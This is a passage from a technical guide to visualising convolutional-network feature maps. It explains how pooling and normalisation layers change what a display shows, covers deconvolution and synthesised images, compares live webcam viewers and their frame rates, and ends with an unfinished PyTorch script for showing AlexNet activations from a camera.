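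Max pooling copies the largest activation in each window unchanged. CaffeNet's windows cover every position of the map, so the map's largest activation is always kept in the output. If the display uses one range for the whole layer, starting at zero, white stands for the same activation in conv1 and pool1, and a viewer can compare the two grids directly. Scaling each map separately makes the comparison less reliable. In the left-hand example above, pooling produces four equal values, which separate scaling can turn into a blank tile.

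Pooling mainly discards position. An activation of 8 in a pool1 cell could have come from any of nine units, so the deconvolution method, which traces activations back to pixels, has to record these positions separately as "switches". The loss is most obvious in pool5, which the Caffe notebook draws as a grid of tiles. Each tile covers the whole photograph with 36 cells, down from 169 in conv5.

### What happens when the photograph shifts

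Textbooks often describe pooling as a source of tolerance to small shifts, but in the example this tolerance is only partial. The top-left output cell is 8 in both cases, so a later filter that reads only this cell would give the same output after the bright unit moved. The other three cells drop from 8 to 0.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, explains the problem by splitting max pooling into two operations. The first takes the maximum over a window that moves one position at a time. The second, subsampling, keeps only every second result. If the input to the first operation shifts by one position, its output also shifts by one position. Subsampling breaks this relationship because the shifted values may land on positions that it discards.

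In Zhang's example, max pooling the one-dimensional signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 with windows of two and a step of two gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal by one position puts a 0 and a 1 in each window, so the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The displayed output changes from striped to solid white, although the stripes in the input have only moved.

When a photograph shifts by a multiple of a layer's total step, the layer's maps shift with it and otherwise stay the same, except near the edges. The total step in pool1 is 8 pixels, so an 8-pixel shift moves each pool1 map by exactly one cell. A 4-pixel shift moves the conv1 maps by one unit and changes which units share a pool1 window, so the pattern in pool1 can change as well as move. On a live display, bright spots may grow, shrink or flicker as an object moves slowly across the view, even if the filter that produces them responds equally well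 at every position.

Such changes can affect the network's prediction. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) reports that moving an image by one pixel changed the network's top prediction up to about 30% of the time. The highest rates came from photographs that the researchers had shrunk and placed on a larger background, unlike typical training images. With ordinary crops, the rate was 5% to 14% for the versions of VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 tested.

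Azulay and Weiss also drew feature maps while moving an object vertically. In VGG16, the bright pattern moved with the object, although it changed shape in the last convolutional layer. In two newer networks, the late maps were sharper, but the last ones responded to the object after one shift and not at all after another. To measure this trend, Azulay and Weiss trained a separate classifier on the output of each of many layers. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for classifiers that used early layers, and more often for those that used deeper ones. The absence of a bright pattern in a deep map is therefore weak evidence that the network has no detector for the object. Moving the photograph by a few pixels and running the network again is an easy check.

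Zhang's remedy is to blur the result of the first operation slightly before subsampling. In the striped example, this gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original signal and 0.75 everywhere for the shifted one, so the two results are much closer than before. With the strongest blur he tested, ResNet-50 gave shifted copies of a photograph the same classification 2.1 percentage points more often, and its accuracy rose slightly. With this change, the maps after pooling should look softer than those from standard max pooling.

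### Average pooling

Average pooling replaces each window with its mean. In the 5×5 example, the same cells are nonzero as with max pooling, but each has a value of 8/9 (about 0.89) because the other eight units in its window are zero. An isolated peak therefore fades to a ninth of its strength, while the inside of a large, evenly bright area keeps its brightness. The result looks like a blurred, smaller copy of the original map, whereas max pooling gives sharp peaks that take up more space.

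*Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) describes this averaging as a blurring filter that makes a network more tolerant to shifts than max pooling does. Zhang likewise treats average pooling as subsampling with a weak blur. The blur is weak enough that shifting the striped signal still changes the output from 0, 1, 0, 1 to 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. The pattern disappears, but the total stays at 2, whereas with max pooling it doubled from 2 to 4.

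Early convolutional networks used average pooling. Zhang writes that max pooling later became standard because it gave better results on tasks. Both are still used, often in the same network, so it is worth checking which one a layer applies before interpreting the width of its bright areas.

### Global average pooling

Many classifiers end with a layer that averages each feature map over its whole area. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this as a replacement for the final fully connected layers. If CaffeNet had such a layer after conv5, the layer would reduce the 256 maps of 13×13 to a list of 256 numbers, one per map.

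The natural way to display the output of global pooling is a bar chart with one bar per channel. Software written for feature maps might instead treat each number as a 1×1 map and draw a 256-channel layer as a grid of 256 plain squares. This works if the software scales the whole layer by one range, but it fails if the software scales each map separately, because the range and standard deviation of a single number are both zero.

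A bar doesn't show where the channel responded or how widely. A 13×13 map with one activation of 169 and 168 zeros has an average of 1, as does a map with an activation of 1 everywhere. The first might come from a small object that strongly excites one unit, and the second from a faint texture across the whole photograph. Readers can tell the two apart if the map from the previous layer is drawn beside the bar.

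The last convolutional layer in *Network In Network* has one channel per class, and each channel's average goes straight into softmax. In a bar chart of these averages, each bar represents a named class, and the feature map it summarises shows where in the photograph the evidence for that class is. ResNet-50 also averages its final maps, but its channels do not correspond to classes. Another layer of weights turns the averages into class scores, so a tall bar could raise or lower the score for any given class.

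Azulay and Weiss prove that averaging over the whole map keeps the bars still when an object moves, provided every layer moves its window one step at a time. The map then only slides, so its sum stays the same. Subsampling breaks this guarantee. Their example is a channel that responds only when a part of an object is exactly at the centre of its receptive field. If the network keeps every second position, the channel responds when the part is centred on an even pixel but not an odd one, so its bar would drop to zero after a one-pixel shift. A channel that responds more broadly loses less, since some of its response always lands on a position that the network keeps.

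### Convolutions that replace pooling

Some networks shrink their maps without pooling. A convolution with a step of two computes its dot product at every second position in each direction, which leaves about a quarter of the units. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes two ways to replace pooling with such convolutions. The first removes the pooling layer and increases the step of the convolution before it. The second replaces the pooling layer with a convolution that has the same window size and step, and as many output channels as input channels.

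In both cases, the before-and-after comparison no longer works. The first option never computes the full-size map, so there is no earlier map to compare with. The second computes it, but each new map combines all the incoming channels using learned weights. Tile 40 after the layer is therefore not a smaller version of tile 40 before it, even though the two grids have the same number of tiles. Some weights may be negative, so an area that was bright in many incoming maps could be dark in the new one.

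Zhang counts five max pooling layers in VGG, one in ResNet and none in MobileNet-v2, which shrinks its feature maps with five convolutions that have a stride of two. A viewer who wants to study pooling will learn more from an older network such as CaffeNet.

### Local response normalisation

CaffeNet's norm1 and norm2 layers reduce an activation when channels with nearby numbers are also active at the same position. Caffe's *Local Response Normalization (LRN)* describes this as "a kind of 'lateral inhibition'", a term from neuroscience for active cells dampening the activity of their neighbours. The output for channel *k* at row *i* and column *j* is:

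b(k, i, j) = a(k, i, j) / (1 + (α/n) · Σ a(m, i, j)²)^β

Here n is the number of channels in the sum, and m runs over channel *k* and the channels on either side of it. Caffe's *imagenet_val.prototxt*, a file that defines CaffeNet, sets n to 5, α to 0.0001 and β to 0.75 for both layers. Each sum therefore covers channels k − 2 to k + 2, and α/n is 0.00002.

If an activation is 100 and its four neighbouring channels are all zero at that position, the sum of squares is 10,000. The divisor is then (1 + 0.2)^0.75, or about 1.15, and the activation drops to about 87. If one of the neighbouring channels is 400 instead, the sum is 10,000 + 160,000 = 170,000. The divisor is then (1 + 3.4)^0.75, or about 3.04, and the same activation drops to about 33.

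The activation of 400 drops even further in absolute terms. Its normalising sum includes the activation itself, so it falls to about 136 even if all its neighbours are zero. Small activations with inactive neighbours barely change, with 10 becoming 9.98. The layer therefore narrows the range between weak and strong responses.

Suppose the strongest activation in pool1 is a 400 with inactive neighbours, which also gives the largest value in norm1. If the display uses one range for each layer, starting at zero, it produces these levels:

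| Activation | Value in pool1 | Brightness | Value in norm1 | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, neighbours inactive | 400 | 255 | 136 | 255 |
| 100, neighbours inactive | 100 | 64 | 87 | 163 |
| 100, beside a 400 | 100 | 64 | 33 | 62 |

Every value decreases from pool1 to norm1, but a viewer switching between them sees the second spot become much brighter and the other two stay nearly the same. The display has stretched norm1's smaller range to fill the full greyscale. Most of the mosaic may therefore look brighter, even though the layer can only make activations smaller. The competition between channels appears as a difference between two spots that were equally bright in pool1.

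With these settings, normalisation can reverse the order of two activations. For an activation with inactive neighbours, the output rises until the input reaches about 316 and then falls. An input of 316 gives about 139, while an input of 1,000 gives 102, so the stronger response looks darker in norm1. Since active neighbours only increase the divisor, no value in norm1 or norm2 can exceed 139. A fixed display range of 0 to 139 would therefore never clip and is a safe choice for video.

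The effect of local response normalisation remains partly visible even when each map is scaled separately, because the divisor varies from place to place. If a channel responds equally to two parts of the photograph and a neighbouring channel responds strongly to only one of them, the two equal spots in pool1 become unequal in norm1, so the shape of the bright area changes however the map is scaled.

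The viewer can often find the cause in the mosaic. In a grid that fills row by row, the two tiles on each side of a map show the channels that take part in its normalisation sum. At the end of a row, the sum continues with the first tiles of the next row. The order of channels matters in pool1 and pool2, unlike in conv5, which has no normalisation after it. Swapping two distant channels before norm1, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, would change which activations suppress which, and so change the network's output. The order doesn't directly indicate what the channels respond to; it is just the order the network had throughout training.

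Recalculating norm1 in another library can give different values even with the same parameters, because the formula may differ. According to its documentation, Chainer, a Python library for neural networks, uses 2 instead of 1 in the divisor by default and does not divide α by n. With the same α, β and window size, an activation of 100 with inactive neighbours becomes about 44 in Chainer instead of 87. The resulting mosaic would look plausible, but its values would be wrong for CaffeNet.

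### Batch normalisation

Later networks mostly use batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization* to make training faster. They place it between a convolution and its ReLU, so its inputs can be negative. During training, it subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a scale γ and adds a shift δ, both learned separately for each channel.

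During inference, the layer uses a mean μ and a variance v estimated from the training data, and these stay fixed. The calculation for every unit x in a channel is then:

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(v + ε) + δ

The constant ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Everything except x is fixed, so the formula reduces to:

y = s · x + t, where s = γ / √(v + ε) and t = δ − s · μ

Each channel has its own s and t, which are the same at every position and for every photograph. Wu and He (2018) write in *Group Normalization* that batch normalisation performs no normalisation at test time, because the statistics come from the training set. If a channel responds unusually strongly to a photograph before the layer, its response will still be unusually strong after it.

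If batch normalisation multiplies map A from the display-scaling example (values 0, 2, 4 and 10) by s = 0.5 and adds t = −1, the result is −1, 0, 1 and 4. If the display scales each map from its own minimum to its own maximum, the brightness levels are 0, 51, 102 and 255 both before and after the layer. The scaling cancels s, just as it cancelled the factor of 200 in the earlier example, and it also cancels t. Chollet's rule also cancels both. A viewer flipping between the two grids would see no difference and might conclude that the layer does nothing.

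The effect becomes visible after ReLU, which turns the four values into 0, 0, 1 and 4. The unit with a total of 2 can no longer be distinguished from the unit with a total of 0, whereas without batch normalisation ReLU would have left both totals unchanged. The constant t therefore helps determine which units stay active, even though it is invisible in a separately scaled picture. A palette with white fixed at zero shows the effect before ReLU, since the first unit turns from white to blue and the second becomes white.

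Training can produce a negative γ, which makes s negative. If s is −0.5 and t is 1, the same map becomes 1, 0, −1 and −4. Separate scaling gives 255, 204, 153 and 0, the photographic negative of the original. After ReLU, only the first unit is active. The channel then responds where the filter's total was lowest, so someone who saw only the map before normalisation would look in the wrong part of the photograph for what activates the channel.

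A shared range for the whole layer shows changes in relative strength between channels. Before normalisation, map B from the same example looks black beside map A because it is 200 times weaker. If map B's channel was also 200 times weaker throughout the training data, its standard deviation is 200 times smaller too. With the same γ and δ, and ignoring ε, its s is 100 and its t is −1. Its values become −1, 0, 1 and 4, so the two tiles now look identical. Batch normalisation can make a grid with a few bright channels and many dark ones look much more even, because it corrects for each channel's usual strength.

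### Why the batch normalisation layer may be missing

A programmer looking for these layers in a deployed network will often find none. The calculation s · x + t follows directly after the convolution, which is also a weighted sum plus a constant, so the two can merge into one. If the convolution has weights w and a bias b, then:

s · (Σ w · u + b) + t = Σ (s · w) · u + (s · b + t)

Here u stands for the inputs under the filter. The merged layer is an ordinary convolution with weights s · w and bias s · b + t. It gives the same output with less computation, so software that prepares a network for deployment commonly merges the layers.

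The vertical edge filter from the first example has weights of −1, 0 and 1 in each row and a bias of −2. Merging it with a normalisation layer that has scale s = 0.5 and shift t = −1 gives weights of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and a bias of 0.5 × (−2) − 1 = −2. At the edge, the weighted sum is 6 and the total is 6 − 2 = 4. Without merging, the filter's total is 12 − 2 = 10. Normalising that total gives 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, the same result. After merging, the software never computes the 10, so it cannot draw a map of the values before normalisation. Recovering that map requires the unmerged network, because s and t cannot be calculated from the merged weights alone.

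A convolution and the normalisation that follows it can be merged only if nothing nonlinear comes between them. A ReLU between them would set the convolution's negative outputs to zero before normalisation, and no single convolution could reproduce the result.

Even an unmerged network may not keep a separate copy of the normalised values. In a deployment file hosted by MindSpore, a deep-learning framework, the first convolution writes its output to the array "conv1". Three layers then overwrite this array in turn: batch normalisation, a layer that applies the learned scale and shift, and ReLU. Reading "conv1" after the forward pass therefore returns the result of all four steps. A relative of CaffeNet hosted by MIT CSAIL writes the normalised values to a new array, "bn1", but then applies ReLU to that array in place. Comparing "conv1" with "bn1" shows the combined effect of normalisation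 and ReLU, and a dark area in the "bn1" grid could be due to either.

### Layer and group normalisation

Some networks instead calculate the mean and standard deviation from the current image, during inference as well as training. Wu and He describe several methods with the same formula, which subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift for each channel. The methods differ in which activations share a mean and a standard deviation:

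| Method | Activations that share a mean and deviation | Source of these statistics during inference |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | one channel, all positions, all images in the batch | training data |
| Layer normalisation | all channels and positions of one image | current image |
| Group normalisation | a group of channels, all positions of one image | current image |
| Instance normalisation | one channel, all positions of one image | current image |

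Wu and He developed group normalisation for training with few images at a time, when batch statistics become unreliable. With two images per processor, their ResNet-50 had an error of 24.1% with group normalisation and 34.7% with batch normalisation. With 32 images per processor, batch normalisation was slightly better, at 23.6% against 24.1%.

For a single photograph, layer and group normalisation look much like batch normalisation. All positions in a channel share the same mean, deviation, scale and shift, so the layer again computes s · x + t for that channel. If each map is scaled separately for display, this change is invisible, except that a negative s inverts the picture. Unlike in batch normalisation, s and t depend on the photograph, so the difference appears when the photograph changes.

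Suppose a group contains two channels with four units each. The first has the values 0, 2, 4 and 10, and the second is zero everywhere. The eight values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 3.3. With a learned scale of 1 and a shift of 0, the 10 becomes (10 − 2)/3.3, or about 2.4. If an object then appears in the image and raises one unit of the second channel to 40, while the first channel's values stay the same, the mean rises to 7 and the standard deviation to about 12.9. The 10 now becomes about 0.23. The normalised value of the 4 changes from positive to negative, so ReLU sets it to zero.

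On a live display, the first channel would fade when the object appeared. A program that recalculates its brightness range for every frame can produce the same fading as an artefact, but here the activations themselves have decreased, and the next layer receives the smaller values. The viewer can tell the two apart only if the display uses fixed limits. With batch normalisation in inference mode, the first channel's values would not have changed.

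Instance normalisation normalises each map separately, much as Chollet's display rule does. Two maps that differ only by a positive factor become identical inside the network, apart from the effects of ε and the learned scale and shift. A dim map that becomes bright after this layer has therefore gained strength relative to the others, and the strength of its original response is no longer available to later layers.

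Unlike batch normalisation, these three methods cannot be merged into the preceding convolution, because their statistics depend on the image. A programmer can therefore usually find them in a deployed network and read the values before and after them. Some newer convolutional networks, such as ConvNeXt, use a version of layer normalisation that calculates a separate mean and standard deviation across the channels at each position. The rescaling then varies from place to place, as in local response normalisation, so it can change the pattern inside a map even when the display scales every map separately.

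## Live tools that show activations from a camera

A live viewer lets a user hold an object up to a camera, turn it or cover half of it, and immediately see which feature maps change. In 2014, Yosinski and Lipson demonstrated *Playing with Convnets* at the NIPS machine-learning conference, connecting a video camera to a trained network so that audience members could watch the activations they caused. This demonstration led to the Deep Visualization Toolbox, an open-source webcam tool that Yosinski and colleagues released in 2015.

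The toolbox shows the activations for the current frame next to reference pictures of what generally excites the selected channel. Some of these pictures take a fraction of a second to compute and others take many hours, so it computes part of its display live and loads the rest from disk.

### One frame from camera to screen

The toolbox comes with a trained network, caffenet-yos, that has nearly the same architecture as CaffeNet. It takes a 227×227 image, while a webcam frame may have 1,280×720 pixels. If software crops the frame to its central 720×720 square and shrinks it to fit, each input pixel covers just over three camera pixels in each direction. A coin 40 camera pixels wide shrinks to about 13 input pixels, less than the spacing between neighbouring conv5 cells. Users therefore need to hold small objects close to the lens.

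The software then subtracts the average ImageNet image, pixel by pixel, and runs the forward pass. For CaffeNet, the filter sizes and output shapes imply that this pass requires about 720 million multiplications, over 90% of them in the five convolutional layers. The toolbox then displays the activation maps of the user's chosen layer in a grid and enlarges the selected channel in a separate pane. It repeats these steps for each frame.

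Many webcams adjust their exposure automatically, so a sheet of white paper near the lens can make the camera darken the whole frame. The feature maps then change even in regions far from the paper, and the user may wrongly attribute this change to the network rather than the camera. Locking the exposure prevents this.

### The panes

| Pane | Question it helps answer | When the software computes it |
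|---|---|---|
| Input | What is the network receiving? | live |
| Whole-layer grid | Which channels respond to this frame? | live |
| Selected channel, enlarged | Where in the frame does this channel respond? | live |
| Backward projection | Which pixels in the frame are behind the response? | live |
| Nine synthesised images | What excites the channel when no photograph limits the choice? | in advance |
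| Nine top images | Which training photographs excited it most? | in advance |
| Deconvolutions of the top images | Which parts of those photographs are behind the response? | in advance |

The grid and the enlarged channel show that something in the middle of the frame activates a channel, but they are too coarse to identify it. A conv5 cell can depend on a region 163 pixels wide, so a cell that is active for a face might depend on the eyes, the hairline or a collar. The backward projection is meant to narrow this down by tracing the response to individual pixels.

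If a channel stays dark whatever the user holds up to the camera, the top images in the reference panes may suggest something else to try, such as a printed photograph of a dog. These images can also mislead, because nine patches from 1.3 million photographs show only a channel's strongest responses. Yosinski and colleagues mention a conv5 channel that had dog faces in its top nine images but also responded to flowers on a blanket.

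The reference pictures cannot be computed live because searching the training set for the nine highest activations of every unit took 40 hours, at about nine photographs a second, according to the toolbox's readme, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *DeepVis Toolbox*. Users instead download the finished pictures as 1.1 GB of JPEG files, and the toolbox loads the relevant ones when they select a channel.

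These files exist only for caffenet-yos. The live panes work with any network that runs in Caffe, but the user has to compute the reference pictures for other networks separately.

### Deconvolution, step by step

Deconvolution starts from an activation and works backwards to an image. Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, adapted it from an earlier method for unsupervised learning. The software first runs the photograph through the network and records which position held the maximum in each pooling window. Zeiler and Fergus call these records "switches". The software then keeps the activation under study and sets all the others in that layer to zero. Finally, it works back through the layers to the pixels by unpooling, rectifying and filtering.

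The first two are easy to follow in a small example with 2×2 pooling windows that don't overlap:

```
before       after      signal       after         after
pooling      pooling    coming back  unpooling     rectifying
1 0 3 2      5 3        2 -1         0 0 -1 0      0 0 0 0
5 2 0 1      1 4        0  3         2 0  0 0      2 0 0 0
0 1 0 0                              0 0  0 0      0 0 0 0
0 0 4 0                              0 0  3 0      0 0 3 0
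```

In the forward pass, the maximum of the top-left window was the 5 at the start of the second row. The signal returning to that window is 2, so unpooling puts the 2 where the 5 was and fills the rest of the window with zeros. Without the switches, the software would have no record of which of the four positions held the maximum. Rectifying then sets the −1 to zero. Zeiler and Fergus include this step because feature maps after ReLU contain no negative values, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't either.

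Filtering spreads each remaining number over the layer below. The software multiplies each filter weight by that number and adds the results to the window that the filter was applied to in the forward pass. Where windows overlap, the contributions add up. With the vertical edge filter whose rows are −1, 0, 1, a 3 adds −3, 0, 3 to each row of its window. This makes a small patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, the pattern the filter detects. In practice, the software flips each filter vertically and horizontally and runs an ordinary convolution, which gives the same result.

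The signal from a conv5 channel in CaffeNet goes back through the filters of conv5, conv4 and conv3, the switches of pool2, the filters of conv2, the switches of pool1 and the filters of conv1. The software rectifies the signal before applying each set of filters. Zeiler and Fergus leave out normalisation on the way back. The result has the same dimensions as the input image, so the toolbox can show it as a picture beside the camera frame.

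### How far to trust a projection

The toolbox can also project backwards with ordinary backpropagation, which computes how much a slight change in each pixel would change the chosen activation. This uses the same switches and filters as deconvolution but handles ReLU differently. Backpropagation blocks the signal at every unit that was zero in the forward pass, while deconvolution blocks it wherever it is negative, regardless of the forward pass.

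Suppose a signal of 2 returns to a unit that was inactive, and a signal of −3 returns to a unit that was active. Backpropagation passes on 0 and −3, while deconvolution passes on 2 and 0. The −3 means that the active unit was reducing the chosen activation, so deconvolution omits evidence against the response. It also includes the 2 in the picture, although that unit contributed nothing on this photograph. Zeiler and Fergus also tried the rule from backpropagation and found the results "significantly less clear". Clarity is a reasonable basis for choosing a display, but a clearer picture isn't necessarily a more accurate account of the computation.

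The projections were tested by covering parts of photographs with a grey square. When the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, the total activation in the feature map fell sharply. This is good evidence that the projections show the right region, but weaker evidence for the fine detail inside it. The switches come from the photograph and put lines and edges back where the photograph had them, so a projection will look like a piece of the photograph even if the channel's response depends on only some of those edges.

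Zeiler and Fergus also acknowledge that a projection shows one activation at a time, not the joint activity of a layer, although the next layer combines many channels.

Projections can still correct a wrong guess about a channel. In one case, the top patches for a feature map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common. Their projections showed mostly background grass, which a viewer looking at the foreground objects would probably have missed.

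Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to look for faults in AlexNet. Its second layer showed artefacts that they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4, so they reduced the stride to 2 and the filters from 11×11 to 7×7. The changed network had a top-five error of 16.5% on the validation photographs, compared with 18.1% for their replica of AlexNet. However, they had also replaced some sparse connections with dense ones, so the changes prompted by the pictures may not account for the whole improvement.

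### How the synthesised images arise

The synthesised images come from repeated small changes to a starting picture. At each step, the software computes the update:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

Here x is the image, a is the activation to increase, and the gradient ∂a/∂x is how much the activation changes with a small change in each pixel. The step size η sets how far the image moves along the gradient. The regulariser r then makes the image slightly more like a natural photograph, or at least less like noise.

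Yosinski and colleagues use four regularisers:

- Decay multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1, so that a few extreme pixels don't dominate.
- Blurring removes fine repetitive patterns. It is relatively slow, so the software can apply it only every few steps.
- Clipping by size sets a pixel to zero if its red, green and blue values are all close to zero already.
- Clipping by contribution sets a pixel to zero if it has little effect on the activation.

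The software estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's value by its gradient, adding the results for the three colours and taking the absolute value, because measuring the contributions exactly would require a forward pass for each of the 51,529 pixels. The ImageNet average is subtracted from the network's input, so a value of zero means average colour, not black.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest that the need for blurring comes from the first layer. In that layer, they report, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. Later layers may compensate by giving the fine filters larger weights, which would then amplify fine patterns when the gradient passes back through the network.

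The researchers tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complement one another. Most of the published images use a decay of 0.0001, a blur of width 1 every four steps and no clipping. They picked the settings by looking at the results, so the images look recognisable partly because of that choice. The nine images for each channel start from different random pictures, and their differences give some idea of how much the input can vary while the channel still responds.

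### What "real time" demands

At 30 frames per second, a program has about 33 milliseconds for each frame. If capture, the forward pass and drawing run one after another, their times add up. If they run in parallel on successive frames, the slowest step sets the frame rate. Each frame still goes through all three steps before the user sees it, so even a smooth display can lag behind the user's movements.

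A program also has to discard frames that it has no time to process. Suppose the camera delivers 30 frames a second and the network handles 18. If the program queues every frame, 120 are waiting after ten seconds, and the mosaic is nearly seven seconds behind the scene. Keeping only the newest frame avoids this delay. The user misses some frames, which hardly matters when the purpose is to see how the maps respond to a moving object.

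Mital's *Real-Time Object Recognition with ofxCaffe* (2015) gives an impression of what a laptop could do when the toolbox appeared. These are his approximate rates on a 2014 MacBook Pro with a 1,280×720 webcam, with the time per frame calculated from them:

| Network | Frames per second | Milliseconds per frame |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 24 | 42 |
| CaffeNet | 18 | 56 |
| CaffeNet, 8×8 grid of predictions | 12 | 83 |
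| VGG, 16 layers | 7 | 143 |
| VGG, 19 layers | 5 | 200 |
| CaffeNet, 34×17 grid of predictions | 1 | 1,000 |

GoogLeNet was faster than CaffeNet even though it is much deeper, possibly because CaffeNet has roughly nine times as many weights, mostly in its fully connected layers, and the processor has to fetch them from memory for every frame. The two grid versions classify many overlapping parts of the picture instead of the whole picture at once. Increasing the number of predictions from 64 to 578 cut the rate from 12 frames a second to 1.

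Despite their speed, Mital found that the networks often jumped between categories when the scene barely changed, and that they labelled his hand a band-aid with a probability above 0.5. He got better results with a single object in front of a plain background, which is also a sensible way to start with a live viewer.

### Current speeds

Speed depends as much on the processor as on the year. The programmer jjennings955 reports that *visbox* runs at 20 to 30 frames per second or more on several graphics processors (GPUs), including one in a laptop, but at only 0.5 to 2 on a desktop computer's main processor. The viewer's example server runs VGG-16, one of the slow networks on Mital's list.

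Browsers were already fast enough for small networks by 2020. In *Fast client-side ML with TensorFlow.js*, Yuan gives times for MobileNet, a network designed for phones. On a 2018 MacBook Pro, MobileNet took 19.6 milliseconds with WebGL, an interface that lets web pages use the GPU, and 893.5 milliseconds in plain JavaScript. On an iPhone XS, it took 18.1 milliseconds with WebGL.

Larger networks offset the speed gains from newer hardware. Software Mansion's *Inference Time* lists 100 milliseconds for EfficientNetV2-S on an iPhone 16 Pro and 180 on a Samsung Galaxy S24. This limits the iPhone to ten frames a second, not counting the time needed to draw the display. A user who mainly wants to watch feature maps may be better off with a small network than a larger, more accurate one.

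The main browsers, Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari, now all support WebGPU, a newer interface between web pages and the GPU (Beaufort, 2025, *WebGPU is now supported in major browsers*). *GenomeOcean Anywhere* (2026) reports that a model for genome sequences runs in Chrome at 71% to 76% of the speed of the same WebGPU program outside the browser. The figure may differ for convolutional networks, but it suggests that the browser is no longer the main obstacle to a live viewer.

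### The cost of copying and drawing

A forward pass takes far more arithmetic than drawing the activations. CaffeNet's 720 million multiplications produce fewer than 900,000 activations, or about 3.6 MB at 4 bytes each. At 30 frames a second, that is about 108 MB a second, which a desktop computer can easily move. The first convolution of VGG-16 alone produces 64 maps of 224×224, or 12.8 MB, and its mosaic is 1,792 pixels wide. A viewer that reads only the layer on the screen, as the toolbox does, avoids moving most of this data.

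For small layers, the fixed overhead of each transfer can matter more than the amount of data. In *GenomeOcean Anywhere*, a single WebGPU call with one row of input took 0.04 to 0.06 milliseconds on the GPU but about 2.3 milliseconds in total, including the upload and the copy back to ordinary memory. If a viewer read 14 layers of CaffeNet one after another at 2.3 milliseconds each, the reads would take 32 milliseconds, almost all the time available for a frame. Packing the layers together and copying them once would be faster, as would keeping the activations on the GPU and converting them to pixels there.

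Drawing the maps one by one creates the same kind of problem. *Characterizing WebGPU Dispatch Overhead for LLM Inference Across Four GPU Vendors* (2026) measures the overhead of a dispatch, the command that starts a piece of work on the GPU, at 24–36 microseconds with the graphics interface Vulkan and 32–71 microseconds with Apple's Metal. The measurements come from language models, but WebGPU causes the overhead, so it should be similar for other networks.

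At these rates, converting the 256 maps of conv5 with a separate dispatch for each would add about 6 to 18 milliseconds. Converting all 2,336 feature maps of CaffeNet this way would add 56 to 166 milliseconds, which could be longer than Mital's laptop needed for the entire frame. A single dispatch that converts the whole mosaic adds less than a tenth of a millisecond of overhead. Speeding up a slow live display therefore doesn't always require a faster network. Timing the program with the drawing switched off will show where the delay comes from.

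### Later viewers

Several later programs kept the camera and the grid but dropped most of the other panes. ml4a's *Convnet Viewer* only lets the user step through each layer's activation maps for a webcam feed or a single image. visbox provides a similar display for Keras, with a separate viewer and server so that a laptop can show activations from a network running on a more powerful machine. visbox doesn't support networks with branches, such as ResNet, and its readme describes the server as "extremely insecure".

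Browser versions need no installation. Willison's *deeplearn.js imagenet webcam demo* describes a 2017 demonstration that classified webcam images with SqueezeNet, a small network, and drew its layers live. The toolbox had to synthesise images in advance, but *Interactive Feature Visualization in the Browser* (Sietzen and Waldner, 2019) presents a tool that does this interactively, showing the generated image and the feature maps as they change during optimisation.

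*asanAI* (2025) describes a browser toolkit that draws Grad-CAM heatmaps over a live camera image. The toolkit also displays synthesised images but labels them "Feature Maps", the usual name for activations.

Live tools also exist for microcontrollers. *WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers* (Ellis, 2026) presents webmcu-vision-web, a browser program that connects to a camera board costing $15 to $40. The board runs a network with two convolutional layers and 20,595 parameters at 6.3 frames per second. At each of the 29×29 positions in the second layer, the board takes the highest activation among the eight channels. It sends these values to the browser, which draws them as a heatmap.

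Sending one map instead of eight cuts the transfer time from about 0.8 seconds to about 0.1 seconds at the serial connection's nominal speed. Ellis reports that the heatmap lowers the frame rate by only about 0.2 frames per second, so the board probably sends the data while processing the next frame.

Ellis suggests moving an object and checking whether the bright area follows it or stays on the background. This can reveal a badly chosen training set, but a bright area on the object is weaker evidence than he implies when he writes that the heatmap shows which regions "drive the prediction". Each cell depends on only 8×8 pixels of a 64×64 image, so it may be responding to any edge. On a plain background, most edges belong to the object, so it can appear bright regardless of what the network has learned about cups. Taking the maximum also discards which channel produced the activation, and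 a strong activation may lower the predicted class's score in the final layer.

### Which tools remain usable

The original toolbox is now hard to recommend for new work. When Ecosyste.ms last checked the toolbox's repository in February 2024, the latest change was from January 2020 and 95 issues were open. The toolbox also needs a modified version of Caffe that users must compile. visbox has no published releases, and its installation instructions specify Python 3.5, which lost official support in 2020. webmcu-vision-web, released in April 2026, is the newest of these viewers, but it supports only one small network. The library behind the 2017 demonstration became TensorFlow.js, and Google now promotes LiteRT.js as its faster successor for models in the .tflite format.

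For a current network, writing the live part from scratch is often easier than reviving an old viewer. This PyTorch program uses OpenCV, a library that reads the camera, to show the last convolutional layer of AlexNet after ReLU:

```
import cv2, torch
from torchvision import models

weights = models.AlexNet_Weights.DEFAULT
model = models.alexnet(weights=weights).eval()
prepare = weights.transforms()
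saved = {}
LIMIT = 10.0   # replace with a maximum measured in advance

def keep(module, input, output):
    saved["maps"] = output[0].clone()

model.features[11].register_forward_hook(keep)
camera = cv2.VideoCapture(0)

while cv2.waitKey(1) != 27:          # Esc stops the program
    ok, frame = camera.read()
    if not ok:
        break
    rgb = torch.from_numpy(frame[:, :, ::-1].copy()).permute(2, 0, 1)
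    with torch.no_grad():
        model(prepare(rgb).unsqueeze(0))
    maps = saved["maps"].reshape(16, 16, 13, 13)
    mosaic = maps.permute(0, 2, 1, 3).reshape(208, 208)
    cv2.imshow("input", frame)
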